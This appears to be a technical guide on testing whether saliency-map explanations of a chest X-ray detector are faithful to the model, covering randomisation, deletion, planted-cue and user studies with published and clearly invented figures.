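The origin of the target matters most for objects the detector missed. A map for a box the radiologist drew looks just like a map for a box the detector reported, so a later reader could take it as proof that the detector had found the nodule.

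For ODAM, the entries should name the layer and the smoothing instead of the masks, and the position needs one map for each border. To save space, a supplier can store a single map when the two are nearly identical, but the record should then state how the supplier compared them and that it found no relevant difference.

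## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Looking at a saliency map doesn't show whether it matches what the model did, and an ordinary X-ray has no correct map to compare it with. Testers therefore check whether the map has the properties of a faithful one. They replace the model's weights to see whether the map changes, cover the highlighted pixels to see whether the score falls, and plant a cue to see whether the map highlights it. They replace the weights first because this takes little time and can rule out a method before the more laborious tests.

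### Replacing the weights

An edge detector is a simple program that marks places where the brightness of an image changes abruptly. It uses no trained model, so its output can't explain a model's decision. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency methods produce strikingly similar pictures. They proposed a test that exposes such methods:

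1. Calculate the map for the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and calculate the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about nodules, so its map should look very different. Testers can also randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

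Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. This variant of the gradient method sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. One of their measures was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

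For example, suppose a map of four pixels has the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. Without signs the two maps are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but with signs it is only 0.2. A supplier who stores only absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a random network for one from the trained network.

In Adebayo and colleagues' other test, the tester trains a second network on the same images until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of the real model. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for a network trained this way. The test requires a full training run, so a supplier would probably do it once for each network design.

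### What a pass or a failure means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a good method can fail the test. Some of the images Adebayo and colleagues used show a single white digit on a black background. A faithful map for a trained model highlights the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. A map for a random network may highlight it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works properly.

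Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained and both photographs when the network was random.

Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, and the trained network labelled only about 77% of the pairs correctly. The objection is still sound, because it follows from the images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. A supplier should therefore run the test on its own X-ray tool instead of relying on published lists of good and bad methods. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method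 that ignores the model, but they doubt that the test can do much more than rule out such methods.

A pass is also weak evidence. A program that drew random speckles would pass, because its map would change every time.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to object detectors. Detectors are harder to test than classifiers because a detector with random weights may no longer report box A. A tester using D-RISE can keep the original box as the target and compare it with the randomised detector's proposals. A tester using a gradient method such as ODAM can use the proposal from the same place in the detector's grid.

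Lago and colleagues tested two explanation methods on a Faster R-CNN that detects lesions in synthetic mammograms, using 150 images, half of them with a lesion. Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect, had higher fidelity than Eigen-CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps. The researchers warn against judging fidelity only by the detector's accuracy after its weights are randomised. Random weights ruin the accuracy whichever method draws the map, so both methods would seem faithful.

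### Deletion and insertion

Researchers use deletion and insertion tests to compare maps for detectors, and the same tests work for classifiers. The tester covers pixels step by step in the deletion test, or adds them in the insertion test, and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls early in the deletion test and rises early in the insertion test.

The table uses the version of the X-ray case in which the model reacts to a metal letter. One map ranks the letter first, and the other ranks the suspicious spot first and the letter last. All scores are invented.

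| Share of pixels covered or added | Deletion, letter first | Deletion, spot first | Insertion, letter first | Insertion, spot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Area under the curve | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

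The area under the curve summarises each column in one number. With five equal steps, it is:

area = 0.2 × (half the first score + the four middle scores + half the last score)

For the first column of scores, this gives 0.2 × (0.465 + 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.015) = 0.27. The letter map does better on both tests, with a smaller area for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

The tester should follow the score of the label that the model gave, even if that label was wrong, because the map is meant to explain it. The tester also needs to repeat the test with the pixels in random order and compare the areas, because on an easy image the score may stay high until almost everything is covered, whatever the order.

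For a detector, the score can be the product of IoU and class score that the search methods use. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, add a separate test for pixels outside the target. They worked with segmentation models, which give every pixel a label. They cover the top 20% of pixels inside the target region, then the top 20% outside it, and calculate the relative drop in the region's score each time:

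drop = (score before − score after) / score before

Suppose the score is 0.80 and falls to 0.40 when the tester covers the pixels inside the box, but only to 0.72 when the tester covers those outside it. As fractions of the original score, the drops are 0.5 and 0.1. Sakib and colleagues divide the outside drop by the inside drop and call the result, here 0.2, leakage. They treat leakage as a fault, but it can be correct. The detector that used a tap to find sinks depended on pixels outside the box, and a faithful map should show them. It makes more sense to store both drops and let the reader judge.

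In one set of tests, a method that covers regions one at a time scored best on the deletion test, while a gradient method was faster and more stable. The deletion test also covers regions, which favours the first method. The ranking differed on the insertion test, where the broadest maps scored best.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

The main objection to both tests is that a half-covered X-ray is unlike any image the model was trained on. When the score falls, the tester can't tell whether the covering hid evidence the model was using or just made the image unfamiliar. A black rectangle in a lung might even look like a sign of disease.

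One answer is to retrain the model so that images with gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far its accuracy falls. If the map is good, accuracy should fall further than it would after removing random pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) write in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several methods came close to random rankings in this test.

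ROAR retrains the network for each method and level of removal, so comparing three methods and a random order at five levels requires 4 × 5 = 20 training runs. It also tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Suppose the map correctly highlights the metal letter, and the tester removes the letter from every image. The new network may then learn to rely on the spot instead, and its accuracy would barely fall even though the map was right about version 2.3.1. ROAR can therefore help a developer choose a method, but it can't check a single stored map.

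Another answer is to keep the model and fill the gaps with something less conspicuous. ROAD does this with fillings meant to keep the altered images close to the training data, so that the model needs no retraining. A simple method is to estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours. However, the filling can restore some of the removed evidence. If the tester removes only the centre of a nodule, an estimate from the surrounding pixels may rebuild it.

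Vision transformers also allow attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's attention calculations, so nothing has to replace the patch.

### Four fillings on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filling matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and tested seven explanation methods on 116 scans. The table gives the deletion areas for four of the methods and for a random order. "Black" and "white" were values outside the range of any scan in the test set, and "darkest value" was the lowest value in the scan itself.

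| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients for the chosen label. With black filling, even the best method was barely better than random order, probably because any black patch disrupted the network. With attention masking, all methods were clearly better than random, so a supplier who had tested only with black filling would have wrongly concluded that the maps were worthless.

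In the results of Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led with all four fillings, and the differences between the two were within the margin of error. The filling mainly changed how far they were ahead of the random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling, but their figures support only this narrower claim.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here. It is exact for some convolutional networks but not for a transformer, so a supplier should test an explanation method on the network in use.

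Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from making its maps for a specific label. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three labels, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Comparing a map for one label with a map for no particular label therefore unfairly favors the label-specific map.

A map's appearance was again a poor guide to its method's score. In one example with a malignant lesion, all the maps for the malignant label highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores differed widely. The study covers one network, which labelled only 57% of the scans correctly, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one.

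### Matching the method to the network

Jia and colleagues tested a possible rule for choosing a method. They expected a map to be more faithful if it comes directly from the values the network uses to reach its decision. By that rule, attention rollout should suit a vision transformer with an extra token, and Grad-CAM should suit networks that keep their information in grids.

In their comparison on semiconductor wafers, they used the explanation method that should suit each of the four networks and applied RISE to all four as a control. They then repeated the comparison on photographs of industrial products. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves from one training run per network.

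| Network and matched method | Wafers, filled with zeros | Wafers, filled with blur | Wafers, RISE, zeros | Photographs, matched method | Photographs, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

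On the wafers, with zeros as the fill value, the results partly fit the rule. Rollout did far better on the vision transformer than a random order, which had an area of 0.480. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the same transformer, the area rose to 0.492, no better than random. But Grad-CAM was also no better than random on the ResNet and the DenseNet, where it should have worked.

RISE beat every matched method on the wafers, but the deletion test favours masking methods such as RISE. On the photographs, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that keep their information in grids.

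Filling a removed region with a realistic substitute, such as a blur, can preserve the evidence the test is meant to remove. A blurred cluster of defects may still look like a cluster, so the score stays high even if the map found the right place. Zeros suit wafer images better because zero already represents the background. For a chest X-ray, neither filling is obviously right, and a supplier should report results for both.

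Jia and colleagues also measured stability, the average similarity between the map for an image and the maps for slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies. DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.891 out of 1, higher than rollout's 0.845. But the Grad-CAM maps highlighted much the same area on most wafers, regardless of where the defect was. A method that produced the same map for every image would get a perfect stability score, so stability is useful only alongside a test of fidelity.

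Their results support testing each combination of network, method and filling more than they support the rule. The experiments on photographs and wafers also differed in several ways, including the task and the networks' pretraining, so the study can't show why the rankings changed.

### Planting a cue

With a planted cue, the tester knows what the map should show. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with the blue dot beside fire hydrants. For a classifier, the steps could be:

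1. Take a set of X-rays, assign the labels at random, and put a small mark on every image labelled "nodule present".
2. Train a network of the same design as the tool. On new images, only the mark can help it.
3. Add the mark to new images and remove it again. If the score doesn't follow the mark, the network hasn't learned the cue, and the test can't continue.
4. Calculate maps for new images with the mark, and count how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie inside it.

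Suppose the mark covers 400 of 40,000 pixels, or 1% of the image. If 320 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels lie inside the mark, the map scores 320 / 400 = 0.80. A random ranking would score about 0.01.

Yona and Greenfeld's test also shows whether a map follows the model or just the image. They added rectangles or circles to some pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Both were right 99% of the time. For the same picture, the maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. An edge detector would have produced the same result for both.

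A planted-cue test gives firmer evidence than a deletion test because it doesn't need masked images to judge the map. But it uses a specially trained network, so passing it supports the explanation method for that network design without showing that each map from version 2.3.1 matches the model.

### Expert outlines and model size

Some studies replace the planted mark with an expert's outline of the disease. The calculation is the same, but because nobody knows whether the model used the outlined area, the result measures the explanation's plausibility rather than its fidelity to the model.

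In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used such outlines to test whether larger models have better explanations. They compared 11 networks, with 7 to 303 million parameters, using five explanation methods on two datasets of chest X-rays and one of pets. Size made no significant difference in 48 of 90 comparisons. The largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small.

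On X-rays with a collapsed lung, the networks separated sick from healthy patients reasonably well, but only 1% to 3% of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside the outlines. The outlines covered 1.4% of the image on average, so a random order would score about the same. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks relied on something outside the outlined areas, such as flaws in the images. The maps might also be wrong. Overlap scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities, but covering the outlined area and running the network again would help.

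They also ran a weight test on the pet photographs, randomising ten layers and calculating 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, the result was 0.71 when the network was trained from scratch and 0.99 when it was pretrained on a large photograph collection. They conclude that the maps of the pretrained network depend more on its weights. But maps of random speckles would also score close to 1, so a high value doesn't prove that a map is good. A supplier needs to test a larger or pretrained version of the X-ray tool separately.

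### A minimum set of tests

Some tests assess the explanation method and need repeating only when the model changes. A deletion test on the image takes little enough compute to run for every stored map. The table includes both kinds of test.

| Test | When to run it | What to compare with | Result to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | For each model version and method | Maps from the intact model | Rank correlation with and without signs |
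| Planted cue | For each network design and method | Random order | Share of the highest-ranked pixels inside the cue |
| Deletion and insertion on a sample of images | For each model version and method | Random orders, a second method, two fillings | Average areas, number of images |
| Deletion on the image itself | For each stored map | 20 random orders, two fillings | Area and rank among the 21 orders |

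The supplier has to run the weight test because it requires access to the weights. A hospital can run the deletion tests itself if it can send altered images to the tool and receive scores.

The last test compares the map's order with 20 random ones. If the map were no better than a random order, it would come first in about 5% of cases (1 in 21). With five steps per order, the test takes 105 runs, or about two seconds at 20 milliseconds per run. Using two fillings doubles this. The random orders should cover patches of about the same size as the map's highlighted areas. Otherwise the test compares compact gaps with scattered ones, which may disturb the model differently.

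Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that accompanies an explanation method and lists its purpose, known limitations and test results. They set no pass marks, because the acceptable level depends on the use. A supplier should therefore choose its limits before running the tests and store them with the results. For the map that ranks the metal letter first, the entry could look like this, with invented values:

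| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and map | Model identifier; hash of the map; method and settings |
| Score followed | "Nodule present", 0.93 |
| Deletion with black filling | 0.27; random orders from 0.41 to 0.58; rank 1 of 21 |
| Deletion with blurred filling | 0.35; random orders from 0.44 to 0.60; rank 1 of 21 |
| Limit set in advance | Rank 1 with both fillings |
| Result | Passed |
| Tests of the method | Link to the scorecard for this model version |

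If the map passes with one filling and fails with the other, the result should be "unclear". A map that fails should stay in the log for developers, with its test result, but the tool should not show it to the radiologist as the reason for the decision.

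## What a tested explanation still cannot show

Suppose the map that ranks the metal letter first has passed its deletion test with both fillings. The supplier has good evidence that the letter influenced the score more than randomly chosen patches did. People often want to learn more from a map. A radiologist may wonder what the score would have been if the spot had been fainter, and a developer may wonder whether the model has other flaws.

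### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether importance values reveal how a model's output changes when someone slightly changes one feature of the input. On an X-ray, the feature could be the brightness of a watermark. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The explanation method is complete, which means that its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline (or its average output over several baselines).
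- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich. It has to include models that combine any chosen behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The baseline must also lie outside the small range of changes being considered, as a black image normally does. Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear.

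Suppose someone uses the values to judge whether a model depends on the watermark. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that depend on it, and specificity is the lowest over all models that ignore it. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of using the values can guarantee better results than guessing.

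The values depend on the baseline, which can be far from the image. The table shows four invented models whose only input is the watermark's brightness, which is 0.5 in the X-ray and 0 in the baseline. Because there is only one input, a complete method must assign it a value equal to the model's score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Importance value |
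|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The watermark gets the same value in A, B and C, but brightening it slightly leaves A's score unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. In D its value is zero, even though D behaves exactly like B near 0.5. A positive value therefore doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and a feature with a value of zero can still affect the score. By linearity, the argument also applies to whole images, because a model can depend on the watermark alone.

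The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For simple models of the form a × x^n − x with a random a, they proved that, with certain baselines, the value has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the values with the actual effects of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed single pixels in small pictures, such as handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can find something as large as the spot.

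The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. If the model itself is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. RISE isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has proved when such masking methods are reliable.

The dependable alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change. At 20 milliseconds each, the runs would take nearly seven minutes. A narrower question, such as what happens when the letter is covered, needs only one extra run.

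### When a local explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what a reader already knows. Before the explanation, the reader knows the model's output for one input and the class of functions to which the model belongs. The explanation rules out every function that would have received a different one. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the group can fit random signs of +1 and −1 at n random inputs:

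complexity = average over random draws of the highest (1/n) × sum of (sign × output) in the group

Suppose a reader knows that a function of one input is a straight line and that its output at 0.5 is 0.6. If the explanation gives a slope of 0.4, the function must be 0.4 + 0.4x. But if the line may also have tiny ripples, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), the slope at one point no longer shows the overall trend, because this ripple changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by up to 10.

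The proof for gradients builds on this by bending the function that best fits the random signs, in a tiny area around the explained input, until its gradient matches the explanation. Its outputs at the random inputs stay the same, so the group is as flexible as before. The table gives the results for four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
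| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with small gradients and little curvature |
| Counterfactual example | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limit on how fast the output can change |
| SHAP | Decision trees in general | Decision trees with few levels |
| Anchor (a simple rule under which the label mostly stays the same) | Decision trees in general | Decision trees with few levels |

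A supplier can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. Computing maps for a few noisy copies of the X-ray could expose an unstable map, but it would not be enough to support such a guarantee.

Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data and left the consequences for images to later research. Their negative results also assume a reader who knows very little about the model. Someone who knows that a network was trained on X-rays can rule out many strange functions, though it is hard to say which ones. Günther and colleagues still find it hard to imagine current local methods being appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without additional information. Their doubt doesn't apply to the record's output and human-action fields.

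### When methods disagree

A supplier who computes two maps for the same decision may get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted a difference in the most important features, their order or their signs as a disagreement.

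Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose one map of the X-ray ranks the letter first, the spot second and a rib third, while another ranks the spot first, the letter second and the collarbone third. The two maps share two of their top three regions, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is 0, because no region has the same rank in both.

For a ResNet that classifies photographs, LIME and a common version of SHAP agreed closely on the importance of large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This doesn't prove that either is right, because both methods cover regions of the image and fit similar formulas, so they may share the same errors. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 across single pixels. They can disagree without either map being wrong, since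 only integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from a baseline, and the two therefore measure different things.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement and chose a side, they often relied on a method's reputation or on their own intuition. Only 14 participants said how they resolved disagreements at work: seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no solution, and two used measures such as fidelity. These proportions are rough because so few people answered. Relying on intuition is still risky, since in the letter example it would favour the map that highlights the spot.

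Fidelity tests can help choose between maps, but they don't always narrow the choice to one. In Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast MRI, the two leading methods produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion.

Developers can also try to remove the disagreement between explanation methods through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. However, agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct if the model was trained to produce it.

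*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being several models that perform about equally well but use the features differently. One proposed solution uses an ensemble, a collection of trained models. That may help a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a task, but the hospital needs to know what one particular model, version 2.3.1, did.

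For a single decision, it is better to store both maps and test the regions where they differ. If one map highlights the letter and the other highlights the spot, the test takes two runs, one with the letter covered and one with the spot covered.

### False cues that nobody suspects

The two-run test works only if someone has thought to check the letter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a false cue to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than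 10%.

When the testers knew about the tag, the maps highlighted it for the flawed networks, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks, which did not use it. The table shows how closely the maps for hand X-rays resembled a map of the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Flawed network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
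| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

For dog photographs, the gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more in the normal network (0.76) than in the flawed one (0.71). A tag that looked bright in the map was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of these methods revealed it reliably, even when the testers knew what to look for.

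Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about possible false cues. TCAV, one of the methods they saw, measures how much a network depends on a property that the user names in advance. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, with warning |
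|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed networks, though the explanations did make them more cautious (the median fell from 4 to 3). With a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV rejected the networks.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that maps can contain useful information that people fail to see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They also trained a classifier to tell whether a single map came from a flawed network. On maps from new networks, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The flaw therefore leaves traces in the maps, but the classifier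 had learned from networks with the same cue. A supplier who has never thought of the metal letter could not prepare such training data.

Developers who use maps to find faults have a stronger reply, because they don't have to rely on any single map. Averaged maps led Petsiuk and colleagues to the tap above the sinks, and could lead a developer to the metal letter. The developer could then cover it in all the images and measure how far the scores fall. The maps only have to suggest something to test, and a false alarm wastes some computing time. This works best for a visible cue in a fixed place. It would probably miss a blurred background or a scanner's characteristic noise, so maps without suspicious patterns don't show that the model is sound. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect a cue to compute maps for images that contain it, and to do so for the label they suspect it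 favours.

### Place and reason

Even a faithful map that highlights a sensible place does not show why the model made its decision. Suppose the X-ray from the earlier example has no metal letter, and covering the spot lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.20. The map highlights the spot, but the model may have reacted to the round outline, the texture, or a small skin marker beside the spot, so a radiologist who concludes that the model recognised a nodule could be wrong. On a coarse Grad-CAM map, the spot and the marker could fall in the same cell. Poolpol and colleagues warn that a map may overlap with a lesion without showing the evidence the model used.

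A finer map could separate the spot from the marker, but not the outline from the texture, because the outline and texture share many pixels. To distinguish those two, a developer would have to change one property at a time and rerun the model. The scores in this table are invented.

| Change to the X-ray | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Stretch the spot into an oblong of the same brightness and texture | 0.41 |
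| Smooth the texture, but keep the outline | 0.90 |
| Remove the skin marker | 0.92 |

These results suggest that the model relied mainly on the round shape. That would matter to the radiologist, because a blood vessel pointing towards the viewer also looks round. The editing may have changed more than intended, as with any counterfactual image, and the test covers only the properties the developer thought of changing.

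The explanation field should therefore describe the test without interpreting it. It can record that "covering this region lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.20", which others can check, but not that "the model recognised a nodule", which the test does not establish. Even a carefully worded explanation is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the model or image, because people can alter either one to make the maps misleading without changing the decisions.

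### Models built to be interpretable

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions need models whose calculations people can follow directly. Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for developers to use such models instead of post-hoc explanations in these cases, because the explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

For images, one option is a concept bottleneck model. A network first estimates properties that doctors can name, and a simple formula then calculates the score from those properties alone. Suppose it rates the spot 0.8 for roundness and 0.9 for density (all numbers are invented):

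logit = 2.5 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.9 − 1.2 = 2.6

The sigmoid function turns this into the familiar score of 0.93. The radiologist can see that roundness added 2.0 to the logit and density added 1.8. If she thinks the spot is much less round, say 0.2, she can recalculate the logit as 1.1 and the score as 0.75. She doesn't need a separate method to estimate how the properties led to the score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead builds the prediction from groups of features. It argues for groups because separate values for single features fail to describe even some very simple functions. For example, a model may output 0.9 if both the outline and the centre of the spot are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding either part or both lowers the score by 0.8. Separate values of 0.8 would wrongly predict a fall of 1.6 when both are hidden. A single value of 0.8 for the pair, counted only when both parts are visible,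 describes all three cases.

Both designs leave part of the calculation unexplained. The roundness rating still comes from a neural network, which might base it on the metal letter. A group of pixels shows which part of the image the model used, but not why. A concept bottleneck model also requires doctors to label properties such as roundness in thousands of training images, and it can't use a helpful pattern that nobody has named.

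An interpretable model may also be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate than simpler ones, though the difference depends on the task and has to be measured. Suppose the present tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 and an interpretable version has 0.87. Among 10,000 screened patients, 200 of whom have a nodule, the present tool would find 180 nodules and the interpretable version would find 174. A hospital would have to decide whether clearer reasons are worth missing six more nodules, which depends partly on whether radiologists who see those reasons catch more of the model's mistakes.

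## Whether explanations help the people who read them

A saliency map that passes every fidelity test may still be useless to its readers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that automated scores for saliency maps usually disagree with the results of user studies. Whether a map helps also depends on what people are trying to do:

| Task | Example with the X-ray tool | Sign that an explanation helps |
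|---|---|---|
| Deciding the case | A radiologist decides whether the patient has a nodule | More correct decisions, or equally good ones in less time |
| Noticing that the model is wrong | She rejects a score of 0.93 for a patient without a nodule | She rejects more wrong results without rejecting more correct ones |
| Predicting what the model will do | A buyer guesses whether the tool would find a nodule behind a rib | More correct guesses |
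| Finding a fault in the model | A developer discovers that the tool reacts to the metal letter | More real faults found, with few false alarms |

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from 52 publications up to early 2024. Forty-seven of the studies compared people who saw maps with people who saw no explanation. Maps helped in 26 of these, did harm in 14 and made no difference in 33. These counts overlap because some studies found different effects under different conditions. Most participants were laypeople, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. Maps helped more often when the task was about the model than when it was about the image.

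### Deciding the case

Advice from a model often improves medical decisions, but adding a map to the advice usually changes little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the map with much of the prediction's effect.

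Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Saliency maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a tool, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile", and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They excluded 90 articles after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

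Results outside medicine are no better. In a 2021 experiment by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, which Müller describes, people judged whether a label fitted an everyday photograph. This was easy without help, and maps made no difference. When the categories were hard to tell apart and the images had been altered to fool the model, people did worse with maps. In another experiment, maps did not help people estimate the age of faces. Müller suspects that the participants already knew where to look, but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles.

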